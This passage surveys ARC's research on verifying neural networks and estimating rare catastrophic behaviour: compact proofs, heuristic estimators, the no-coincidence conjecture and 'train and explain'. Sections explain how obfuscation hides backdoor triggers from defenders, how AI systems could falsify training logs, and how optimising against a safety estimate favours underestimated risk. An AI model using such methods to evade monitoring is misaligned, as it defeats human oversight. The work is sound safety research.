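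The team first worked out how the networks did it. Each network gives every number in the input a weight, called attention, which grows about 3.4 times with each step up in size. It then copies the number with the most attention to the output. The team used this understanding to write 102 strategies for proving that a network's accuracy is at least some figure, and measured a proof's length by the computing needed to run it. Three of the strategies show the trade-off:

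| Strategy | What it uses | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs the network on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | How the network's parts combine | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also how attention grows with size | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than brute force because it tests only inputs with at most three different numbers. This is enough because attention produces a weighted average, so if no smaller number can cause a wrong answer by itself, a mixture of them can't either. The sub-cubic proof saves more work by grouping together all the numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst about the group. Understanding the network also made the proofs tighter, since knowing which quantities barely varied let the team raise the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to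 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

Small errors caused the most trouble. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, and the team could replace each with a simple approximation that was nearly right. In the real network, the leftover errors stay small when combined. Without a proof of this, however, the error bound has to allow for the worst possible combination, which made it orders of magnitude too large for the guarantee to be of any use.

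Even the cubic proof's bound would be far too loose for assessing the risk of catastrophe. It shows only that the error rate is at most 4.7%, when the true rate is about 0.08%. A proof that a network behaves catastrophically on at most 4.7% of inputs would not help a developer who needs to know whether the rate is closer to 10^-9 or 10^-18.

### What has followed

Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare rival explanations of networks that combine elements of a mathematical group. The newer explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proved how one type of layer, which earlier researchers had left unexplained, helps a network add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.

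People wrote the explanations in this work, but a machine could also supply them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier that takes a network's parameters and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) automates the search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour, and proves that each circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. This is closer to what ARC wants, but agreement within a region doesn't show how often a rare output occurs across a whole distribution.

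ARC funded the compact proofs experiment but doubts that tight proofs are possible for large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof must allow for every way a network's parts could interact, including incidental ones, and these worst-case allowances make the bound looser and looser. Ruling the interactions out is no easier, because it is hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, nobody has even proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0. ARC therefore wants to use heuristic arguments, which assume a lack of structure until somebody points some out.

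## What can a checker guarantee when the explanation is not a proof?

A proof checker can accept a proof from anybody, because a valid proof guarantees its conclusion. The heuristic arguments that ARC wants to use instead don't guarantee theirs. Even if a program confirms that everything in a heuristic argument is true, the argument could still move the program's estimate further from the right answer.

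### Heuristic estimators

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a formally defined quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess at the quantity based on those arguments. A proof checker reports nothing about a statement until it receives a valid proof, but a heuristic estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments. It also has to combine arguments and weigh reasons for a claim against reasons to doubt it, whereas one valid proof settles the matter.

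The default guesses come from the presumption of independence. If you know the probabilities of A and B but not how they are related, you assume they are independent and multiply. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime should be about 1/(ln N)². This suggests there are infinitely many "twin primes", which mathematicians believe but haven't proved. The known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%.

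The same reasoning also predicts, with probability 1, that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many x. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues explain that the estimator's probabilities cover only chance, not the possibility that somebody will notice a connection that completely changes the estimate. So an estimate of 10^-18 for a catastrophe does not measure how likely the explanation is to have missed something.

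Some connections are much harder to notice. Under the presumption of independence, a³ + b³ = c³ should have solutions in positive whole numbers, including about three with a and b up to a million, but it has none. Mathematicians eventually found a formula that turns any solution into a larger one, and then showed that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there can be no large ones either, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

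The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* has a simpler example of how an estimator should respond to arguments. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the 20 whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any digit is calculated, the best estimate for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for the total is 90. An argument here is a calculation of one of the digits. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which moves the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, which moves it back to 90. After all 20 calculations, the estimate is exact.

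With this approach, small leftover errors no longer ruin the answer. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation of the tiny network from the compact proofs experiment. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst about them. Its estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds did. This is encouraging, although people wrote the explanation and could compare its estimates with the true accuracy.

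### Estimates that cannot be right

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs, so that if somebody supplies a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is at least 0.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
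- It treats two quantities as independent unless an argument relates them.

They knew of no estimator with all six. The closest was their own method, cumulant propagation, which works through a circuit step by step and tracks averages and correlations. The explanation lists the correlations worth tracking, and the method treats the rest as zero.

The trouble is that this can produce impossible results. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The explanation gives a correlation of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z, but leaves out the one between X and Z. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

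6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2 × (correlation of X and Z).

If we assume the missing correlation is zero, this comes to −1.2, which is impossible because the average of a square cannot be negative. Two quantities that both follow Y so closely must also be correlated with each other, and a more sensible guess of 0.81 for that correlation gives 0.42. Christiano and colleagues can repair this case, but for more complicated correlations they know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown.

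A related estimator for circuits often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. Rounding a negative estimate up to 0 would hide the problem, but it assumes that what the explanation left out exactly cancels what it included. It would also be a bad way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, because it would report a clearly invalid estimate as zero risk.

### How true arguments mislead

Fixing these faults would not solve the problem of which arguments the estimator receives. As an invented example, suppose ten of the 20 digits average 7 and the other ten average 2. The true total is 70 + 20 = 90, which happens to equal the default guess.

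| Digits reported | Their total | Guess for the rest | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| The ten high ones | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| The ten low ones | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| All 20 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

A checker could recalculate all ten square roots and find every reported digit correct, even though the estimate is off by 25.

Suppose we reward a search for producing a low estimate. Each reported digit replaces a guess of 4.5, so reporting a 2 lowers the estimate by 2.5 and reporting a 7 raises it by the same amount. A search that keeps whatever improves its score will report the low digits and omit the high ones, without needing a false statement or a bug in the checker. A developer who tries two explanations and keeps the more reassuring one does the same thing on a small scale.

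Even an unbiased search can move an estimate the wrong way by chance. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, so the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has made the estimate worse. But errors from chance are usually small, while deliberate selection can cause much larger ones. A sum of a million random terms, each 1 or −1, will usually be within a few thousand of zero. Reporting only the positive terms would push the estimate to about 500,000.

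Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to fix this, but none works in general. One is to add more arguments, but for some infinite sums, carefully chosen arguments can always push the estimate as high or as low as you like. Proving upper and lower limits for the quantity isn't enough either, because selected arguments can sometimes make the estimate swing between the two limits forever.

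Another idea is a debate in which one side looks for arguments that raise the estimate and the other for arguments that lower it. This can give a wrong estimate if one side's arguments each move it further. Suppose that a third of the terms in a long sum equal 2 and the rest equal −1, so the sum is zero. If the two sides take turns revealing one term each, the high side adds 2 every time and the low side subtracts only 1. After 500 turns each, the estimate is 500 too high, even though both sides have been honest and played as well as they could.

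They conclude that people need reasonable beliefs about how the arguments were selected, and that an estimator that assumes nothing about the selection cannot supply those beliefs. Relying on such beliefs gives up one of the best features of proofs, which is that their origin doesn't matter.

They think the problem may be confined to badly behaved quantities, and that for many others there is some argument after which no further argument will change the estimate much. The estimate for twin primes is a good example, since anything that greatly changed it would be a major discovery in number theory. They write that if subtler cherry-picking could distort estimates of arbitrary quantities, it would call their whole project into question. It isn't clear whether the probability of a catastrophe is a badly behaved quantity. A network's output is often the sum of many small positive and negative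 contributions, which looks more like the digits than the twin primes.

### Explanations that just state the answer

A search can also satisfy the estimator by writing the answer into the explanation, without explaining anything. That would require already knowing the answer, so the explanation would be useless for finding it.

The Alignment Research Center fixes this by giving the network a second input, c, called the context. The estimator has to estimate the network's average output for a randomly chosen context, and the search must choose the explanation without knowing which context that will be. If a context is 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 of them, so even an explanation with a trillion numbers couldn't list the average output for every context.

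Under the accuracy requirement, the estimator's squared error, averaged over random contexts, must be no larger than that of sampling with the same computing time. This rules out the crudest kind of cheating, but a bad explanation could still pass in several ways.

The requirement concerns an average, so an explanation that is right about most contexts can be badly wrong about a few, and the dangerous context may be among them. ARC cannot demand accuracy for every context, because a context might encode a complicated program, and the explanation cannot describe the structure of every possible program in advance.

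An explanation may also do well because the answers hardly vary. If the network's average output is nearly the same in almost every context, an explanation that gives only that number can do well on nearly every question.

The comparison with sampling is also too lenient for rare events. An estimator that always returns zero is more accurate than sampling when an event is too rare to show up in the samples, so it would pass on accuracy alone, without an explanation.

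ARC also requires the estimate to be mechanistic, which should exclude such tricks, but it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so no program can check for it. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, but the test does not require this.

### Surprise accounting as a test

A different approach is to score the explanation itself. ARC proposes a method called surprise accounting, which asks how surprising the network's behaviour remains once you have the explanation, and adds how surprising the explanation is:

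total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left in the behaviour.

It measures both in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss. Lower totals are better.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and looks random, but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each of those outputs is a coin toss that came up TRUE, for a total of 256 bits. Each row below adds an observation to the one above it:

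| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three-quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation in the explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the top half, and "something or its opposite" is always true.

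This test penalises a vague explanation because it leaves most of the behaviour surprising. It penalises an explanation with many adjustable details for each detail that just happens to fit, and a table of every output for each entry. The table therefore scores worse than any explanation that identifies a real pattern, though ARC accepts that a table is good enough when there is no pattern to find. The test should also penalise the bare statement "the output is always TRUE" for all 256 coincidences, since it gives no reason for them.

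"Ought to" matters here because someone has to count an explanation's bits, which ARC did by hand in its example. Christiano and colleagues write that they don't know how to define the quality of an explanation, and suggest using its length as a rough proxy for how surprising it is. "The output is always TRUE" is very short, so by that measure it would count as unsurprising, and the test would catch it only if the estimator rejected bare assertions.

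A more worrying explanation could pass even if the counting were perfect. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, one explanation treats the conditions as independent and gives a probability of 10^-18, while another adds a weak interaction between them and gives 10^-9. Suppose the behaviour to explain is a million recorded outputs without a catastrophe. The correct explanation, which includes the interaction, leaves about 0.0014 bits of surprise, and the false one leaves practically none. The correct explanation also needs extra bits to describe the interaction. A search for the lowest total would therefore leave the interaction out, unless it also helped to explain something common. Leaving it out would raise the total more if the score covered every possible input, but calculating that score would require knowing how the network behaves on all of them.

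To decide when to stop looking for a better explanation, ARC proposes comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. In the example, ARC knew they matched because it had built the circuit by copying a random half and reversing it. With a trained network, someone would have to track the optimisation during training, and ARC expects that it would have to search for the explanation at the same time.

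### Unpredictable errors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to describe a good estimator by its errors. Under its proposed "principle of unpredictable errors", an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if the information it already has shows that its estimate is probably too low, it should raise the estimate.

There are two ways to write this as a rule about the estimator's own estimates. "Iterated estimation" requires its current estimate to equal its estimate of what it will estimate after further arguments. In the square root example, once the estimator has the digit for √101, it should estimate both the total and its own next estimate of the total at 90.5. "Error orthogonality" requires roughly that none of its estimates help predict the error in another estimate that already accounts for the same arguments.

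Both rules are sensible, but they are little help in finding an estimator. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting when a question is about its own output and giving the required answer, yet still answer other questions badly. The rules also don't determine what the estimator should return in simple cases, because even the simplest case involves the estimator's own code.

ARC therefore tried a version called accuracy, which tests the errors against real answers. Take a random collection of quantities Y and some feature X that might help to predict them. An estimator is X-accurate if its errors have no overall relationship with X, or in symbols

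E[(Y − estimate) × X] = 0.

For example, let Y be 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers with an average of zero. The estimate 3b is right on average, but anyone who knows a can predict its error, 2a, and add it to make the estimate exact. An estimator that is accurate for every feature in a set is "multiaccurate", and ARC hoped to find one for a rich set of features.

It ran into barriers on two problems. One was to estimate the average product of several jointly normal random numbers, given the correlation between each pair. The exact answer comes from dividing the numbers into pairs, multiplying the correlations of those pairs, and adding up the results for every possible pairing. The number of pairings grows quickly, from three for four numbers to more than 650 million for 20.

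An explanation might supply the totals for some large groups of pairings, and the estimator would have to merge these into one estimate. The standard method is linear regression, but ARC showed that a fast way to calculate the required weights would also solve 3SAT, a logic problem that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. ARC doesn't know how to merge the totals even approximately, but it isn't confident that doing so is impossible.

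The other problem was to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate a permanent, you choose one number from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the results for every possible choice. Simple estimates use the row totals, the column totals or the total of the whole table. Merging these by linear regression can give a negative estimate even when the table has no negative numbers and its permanent therefore can't be negative. ARC knows a natural formula that avoids this, but it isn't accurate in the required sense. Requiring accuracy would therefore rule out this reasonable estimator while still allowing the unreasonable one based on regression.

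ARC rejected accuracy for these reasons and left open how to formalise the principle. Even a successful formalisation might not have dealt with cherry-picking. Someone who knew that a search reports only low digits could predict that the estimate would be too low, but the estimator is given only the digits.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC cannot yet write down a good estimator, so it would be useful to know whether one could exist. Gowers's principle is that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) turns this into the precise claim that a fast checker exists for one kind of coincidence.

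The claim concerns reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has the property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checker V that takes a circuit C and an explanation π, runs in polynomial time (meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input), and meets two conditions:

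- For every circuit C with property P, there is an explanation π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such explanation.

To see why P would be such a coincidence, take n = 10. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of these has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so you would expect about a thousand such cases. The chance of finding none is about 10^-445, or about e^(-2^n) for general n. Some circuits have the property by design, however. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten zeros into ten ones, and a short explanation could be based on this.

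ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could handle most of those by trying a few inputs, without any explanation. Trying inputs doesn't work for property P when n is large. For example, when n is 100, a typical circuit without the property has exceptions, but each input that ends in 100 zeros has only a 1 in 2^100 chance of being an exception.

### What acceptance would mean

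If a proof checker accepts a proof that a circuit has property P, the circuit has P. Acceptance by V would guarantee much less. Neyman gives the example of circuits that leave the first n bits alone and scramble the others with no visible pattern. About 37% of these circuits have P. V must accept every circuit that has P, and since nothing in their structure distinguishes them from the other 63%, it will have to accept those too.

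The 1% allowance for random circuits is also far larger than the fraction of them that have the property. If V wrongly accepted 1% of random circuits, almost every one it accepted would lack the property. A developer's network comes from training rather than random sampling, and training that rewarded passing the check could produce a network that V wrongly accepts.

The conjecture is slightly unclear about whether the 99% refers to all random circuits or only to those without the property. ARC's Jacob Hilton accepts either reading, because he thinks the property is very likely to be rare. If the property turned out to be common, he adds, it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

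If ARC replaced 99% with 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. NP = coNP would mean that whenever a yes-or-no question has short, checkable proofs for one answer, it also has them for the other. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that the share of wrongly accepted circuits could be made arbitrarily small, given an extra assumption called Reduction-Regularity. In the discussion of that argument, one commenter sees no reason why the assumption should hold. According to another comment, keeping the checker fast would require a further, optimistic assumption.

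ARC's belief in its whole programme rests partly on this conjecture. If the conjecture is false, ARC may stop believing that neural networks have the kind of explanations it wants, and change direction. ARC believes the conjecture mainly because of Gowers's intuition, which some of the researchers it has spoken to share and others don't.

### From circuits to wide neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights instead of circuits. The coincidence in their version is that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative.

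This can be a coincidence only if the network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, which depends on its activation function, the simple formula each unit applies to its total input. Dunbar and Aaronson show that, with random weights set in a standard way, the outputs of wide and deep networks become nearly independent exactly when this function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs.

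The ReLU function fails this test. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its average output is above zero, which shifts the outputs for all inputs upward by the same amount. Two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, and the correlation approaches 1 with more layers. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU fixes this. Tanh, another common function, needs no correction because its positive and negative values balance.

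This gives researchers a neural network setting for testing the conjecture, but Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether it is true. Their result is also limited because the network's width may have to grow exponentially with its depth, and because the weights are random, whereas ARC is worried about trained networks.

### Why no estimator has a proof checker's standing

No known heuristic estimator deserves the trust that mathematicians place in a good proof checker. Cumulant propagation comes closest because the Alignment Research Center used it to get its results on wide networks with random weights. But those networks need no explanation, and the accuracy is an average over random weights. On a trained network, the correlations that the method drops may matter most.

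A checker that satisfied the no-coincidence conjecture would be a big step forward, but people might never be able to prove that it worked, even though computer scientists have proved some proof checkers correct. Neyman expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P purely by chance. ARC might still find a specific checker that probably works, but people would have to accept it based on a heuristic argument.

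Christiano and colleagues suggest testing a proposed estimator on a large private set of convincing heuristic arguments to see whether it reaches the right conclusions, even when someone adds misleading arguments. This test would be useful, but a search for explanations can try far more misleading arguments than any test set could contain.

Even a good checker might be too slow. ARC, which doesn't insist on checkable explanations, calculates that using them could multiply the estimator's running time by the size of the network's parameters. For a network with a trillion parameters, the estimator would run at least a trillion times longer, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. For now, a developer who wants to rely on an explanation needs to know how the search chose its contents.

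## Can the way an explanation was found vouch for it?

People trust a lottery result because of how the organisers drew it, since studying the winning numbers reveals little about whether the draw was fair. The Alignment Research Center hopes that people could trust an explanation in a similar way. If a theorem showed that a certain kind of search leads to accurate estimates, people could rely on an explanation because that search produced it, even if nobody had checked its contents.

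### Train and explain

ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as sampling for the same computing time. The basic version says only that a suitable explanation exists, which is no use to a developer who can't find it. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center therefore adds a version called "train and explain":

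1. For every network architecture, there is an estimator G.
2. For every training algorithm T, there is an explainer E. T turns a random seed s into a trained network, T(s). E turns the same seed into an explanation, E(s), and takes at most a constant multiple of the time that T takes.
3. For a random seed and a random question c, G is on average at least as accurate as sampling.

If sampling could afford N runs of the network in the time that G takes, the third condition is

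average of (estimate − true answer)² ≤ (1/N) × average variance of the network's output,

where both averages are over seeds and questions. G also has to be mechanistic, and the random question stops E from just writing down the answer.

The seed stands for all the randomness in training, including the network's starting parameters and the choice of examples at each step. Since E has the same seed, it can follow the whole training run. ARC imagines E adding to the explanation as training adds structure to the network. If E took as long as T, running both would double the computation needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an informal guide to the idea, compares this approach to developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms in a network during training.

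ARC has come closest to doing this for a two-layer network in which the first layer stays random and gradient descent trains only the second. The explainer would read the full transcript of training and write the arrays of coefficients that the estimator needs. In 2025 ARC believed it could produce these arrays, but was still working on an efficient way to turn them into an estimate.

An explainer may not be able to keep up with training in general. If explanations have to be compressed descriptions of networks, ARC doesn't know whether an explainer would have time to find the compression while training finds the structure.

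### The unlucky network

"Train and explain" doesn't require G to verify the explanation. ARC is content with accuracy on average, and it argues that some true and important facts about a network have no short proof.

ARC's example is a training algorithm that tries many random networks and keeps an unlucky one. Suppose there are 10,000 possible inputs and each network's outputs look like 10,000 coin tosses, recorded as 1 or 0. A typical network's average output will be within about 0.005 of 0.5. If training tries a million networks and keeps the one with the highest average, that average will be about 0.524.

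Nothing in the chosen network's structure accounts for the extra 0.024, so an estimator that looks only at structure returns 0.5. An explainer that observed training can report that it kept the highest of a million networks, and the estimator can calculate 0.524 from that. But the explainer has no short way to prove its report from the finished network, so ARC concludes that the estimator has to accept the report without proof.

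Cases like this are why requiring checkable explanations would make the estimator so slow. There are 2^P possible networks with P one-bit parameters. With enough inputs, the average output of the most extreme one is roughly √P standard deviations from the value expected from its structure, so the squared error is roughly P times larger than usual. An estimator that uses only checkable explanations therefore needs P times as many runs. For a network with a billion parameters, an estimate that would otherwise take a minute would take about 1,900 years.

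Real training can't search all 2^P networks. If it compared only a million, the same reasoning would give a factor of about 24 instead of a billion. But an estimator can use the smaller factor only if it is given the number of networks compared, which is another fact about the training run that the finished network doesn't show.

ARC would also accept unverifiable claims in the basic version of the principle, where the explanation "comes out of nowhere". This is reasonable for a conjecture about which explanations exist, but it doesn't help someone handed an explanation of unknown origin, because they can't tell a false claim of bad luck from a true one.

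### Obfuscated code

Michael Winer, who wrote the Alignment Research Center's June 2026 account of its research, gives a stronger reason to watch training. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before but its code is hard to understand. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a powerful form, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. With it, he says, someone could rewrite any algorithm, including a neural network, so that no efficient observer could learn anything from the code beyond how the outputs depend on the inputs. Analysing the finished weights of such a network would be hopeless in the worst case.

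The formal definition guarantees less than this. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) defines it this way: if two circuits have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient program can distinguish their obfuscated versions. The obfuscated code may still reveal something, as long as it would reveal the same thing about both circuits.

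Jain and colleagues showed how to build such an obfuscator if four assumptions hold. Each is roughly that a long-studied mathematical problem is very hard. Earlier designs relied on assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptographers had broken several of them. These four are also unproven, but researchers already used them for other kinds of cryptography.

Even this narrower kind of obfuscation can hide something dangerous. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

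1. The attacker chooses a program.
2. A random draw picks one input as the "trigger".
3. The attacker writes a second program that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with the first program almost everywhere else.
4. The defender receives either the first program with a random input or the second program with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read all of the code and doesn't have to search for the trigger. Even so, Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker who can use any reasonably small circuit can stop every efficient defender from doing noticeably better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible and that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also prove that a defender with unlimited computing time would almost always win this game. So the finished code contains the information the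 defender needs, but nobody could extract it in a realistic amount of time.

In the attack, the first program uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit from each input. For the second program, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it no longer works on the trigger, adds the wrong answer for that one input, and obfuscates the resulting program. A defender who had the original key could easily win by computing the right answer for the input and comparing it with the program's answer.

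Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, but that a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense. An example they credit to Thomas Read shows how a formula can hide an exception without any cryptography. Take the formula x3x4, where writing two inputs side by side means AND, and compare it with

((x1 OR x4x2)x2 OR x4x3)x3.

The two formulas agree on 15 of the 16 inputs and differ only when x1, x2 and x3 are 1 and x4 is 0. The longer formula simplifies to x1x2x3 OR x3x4, which makes the exception easy to see. A version with 100 inputs has one exception among 2^100 possibilities. Its simplified form contains an AND of 99 inputs that is almost never true, which would look suspicious. In the tangled form, every gate receives every combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, so nothing looks unusual. Someone who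 had seen the simple form before it was tangled would know where to look for the exception.

In a trained network, the record of training might serve the same purpose as the original key. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it may contain enough information to detect a hidden trigger despite any obfuscation. But the record of a large training run is enormous compared with the key, and nobody has shown how to use it this way, whereas the defender knows exactly how to use the key.

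Winer is more confident. He wants the explainer to add each new fact to the explanation as the network learns it. Suppose a network learns that some useful refrigerants destroy the ozone layer, and nobody else knows this. The explanation would also contain that fact, so the estimate could account for a plan that relied on it. He thinks an explainer could probably get every such fact from the training process, but that extracting them all from the finished network would be infeasible.

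Winer also suspects that a network's history and a good explanation of it may be closely related. In principle, a short program containing the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed completely describes AlphaZero, a network that learned those games without a training set. But using that description would require repeating the training. He suggests that an explanation might be a list of such programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

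### An average is not a verdict on one run

A developer has one network to release, but train and explain guarantees only an average over seeds. If the compute budget is enough for a million sampling runs and the average variance is 1/4, the condition allows an average squared error of up to 2.5 × 10^-7. An explainer would still meet this condition if its explanations led to perfect estimates for 999 networks in every thousand and errors of one percentage point on every question about the other one, because its average squared error would be 10^-7.

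If that one network caused a catastrophe on 1% of inputs, the estimated rate for it could still be zero. Ordinary sampling would catch these catastrophes, because a million runs would contain about 10,000 of them. But if the true rate were one in a billion, sampling would probably miss them too, and the guarantee would allow an estimate of zero for every seed.

An explainer's average accuracy across seeds is least helpful when a training run looks wrong. Suppose that for one seed in 10,000, the network's behaviour changes abruptly halfway through training. The explainer might be accurate for most seeds and useless for these. A developer who anticipated this could define a new training algorithm that restarts until such a change occurs and keeps that network. The principle covers every training algorithm, so it implies that some explainer is accurate on average for these runs too. But it could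 be a different explainer, and the developer would have to know in advance which oddity to plan for.

### What the training record has to include

In the theory, T covers everything that affects which network comes out. Real developers try different settings, abandon runs that go badly, and choose among several finished networks, so all of this belongs in the record. In the unlucky-network example, a record of only the winning attempt would look like one ordinary random draw, because the evidence of bad luck is in the 999,999 discarded networks.

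The record also has to cover training from the start. Developers often start from a network that somebody trained earlier, perhaps before anyone had an explainer to monitor it. If a problem entered the weights during that earlier training, monitoring the later stages may not reveal it. In the game with the secret key, a defender whose records began after the attacker had obfuscated the second program would be no better off than one with only the finished code.

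Unlike a machine-checked proof, an explanation written from a log depends on the log being accurate. If the log is false, the explanation can be false even if the explainer works perfectly. An intruder, a careless employee or an AI system with access to the training computers could change the log without touching the explainer.

Even a complete and accurate log reveals little about why the training data is the way it is. Winer accepts sampling as a way to learn about the data, because nature, unlike a network's parameters, hasn't been optimised to fool anyone. He makes an exception for data poisoning, where somebody plants harmful examples. The log might correctly list every training example without showing that an attacker wrote a few of them.

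### Training against the estimate

In the last step of Winer's plan, developers train the network until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. This favours networks whose estimates are misleadingly low as well as networks that are safe.

Suppose developers have a thousand networks, each of which causes a catastrophe once in a billion inputs, and they choose the one with the lowest estimated catastrophe rate. The estimates are right on average on a logarithmic scale, but each is typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, the lowest estimate will be about 6 × 10^-13, some 1,700 times too low. The developers will have chosen the network whose risk was most underestimated, which is no safer than the others. Gradient descent can favor low estimates far more strongly than a choice among a thousand networks does.

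Whether train and explain covers this depends on the order in which the principle introduces its parts. The estimator G comes first, so the principle has to hold even for training algorithms designed to exploit G's weaknesses. The explainer E comes after the training algorithm T, so it can be tailored to T. But developers who train against the estimate need an explainer during training, so they must choose E before they have finished specifying T.

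Suppose explainer E1 is accurate for ordinary training. If developers then train the network to lower the estimates based on E1, they have changed the training process. The principle implies that some explainer E2 is accurate for the new process, but E1 may not be. If they instead train it to lower estimates based on E2, the process changes again and may need yet another explainer. They could repeat this forever without finding an explainer that stays accurate when training uses it.

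Sometimes there is such an explainer. In the example of the thousand networks, it could have the estimator multiply every estimate by 1,700. This would roughly correct the lowest estimate without changing which network had it, so the correction would still work if developers used the corrected estimates to choose a network. Gradient descent is harder to correct for, because it can change the network in whatever way the explainer fails to detect. ARC hopes the explainer will detect each change as training makes it, including changes that exploit the explainer, but has no proof of this.

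A safer option is to train against E1 and save E2 for a final measurement. T2 is then a fixed training algorithm that never uses E2, so the principle applies to it. If each explainer needs as much compute as the training it tracks, and the estimates need little, the total is about four times the compute of ordinary training. However, the principle no longer applies if the developers keep adjusting the training until E2 gives a low estimate, because E2 is then part of the training. A company that has spent heavily on a network would be under great pressure to do this.

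### What people would have to check

Under Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism, people need reasons to think a process is reliable. The best reason here would be a proof of train and explain for the kind of network and training that developers use. ARC has no such proof. It also hasn't defined "mechanistic", but that needn't prevent a proof, because the conditions on accuracy and computing time are already precise. However, a proof of those conditions alone would guarantee only that the method matches sampling, so people would need a stronger theorem to cover very rare catastrophes.

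The theorem would also have to come with a method for building the explainer, since knowing that one exists isn't enough to build it. The proof could be too long for people to read, provided a program like Lean checked it, but they would still have to understand the theorem well enough to tell whether it covered a particular training run. For example, a theorem about training that never uses the explainer wouldn't cover a run that did.

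People would then need evidence of what happened in that run. The developer could give an outside auditor the code, the seed, the data and every discarded attempt, and the auditor could repeat the training to see whether it produced the same network. This would take as much computing as the original training, and the computers would have to reproduce every calculation exactly, which large clusters often fail to do. The auditor could instead repeat a random 1% of the steps, starting from saved copies of the network. That would take much less computing, but it would miss a single altered step 99% of the time.

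## Can a record of correct answers justify trust where nothing can be sampled?

Without a theorem about the search, a developer could still test the estimator on many networks whose right answers are already known and count how often it is badly wrong. A long record of success might then justify using it on a network whose right answer nobody knows. So far, most of the tests have used untrained networks with random weights.

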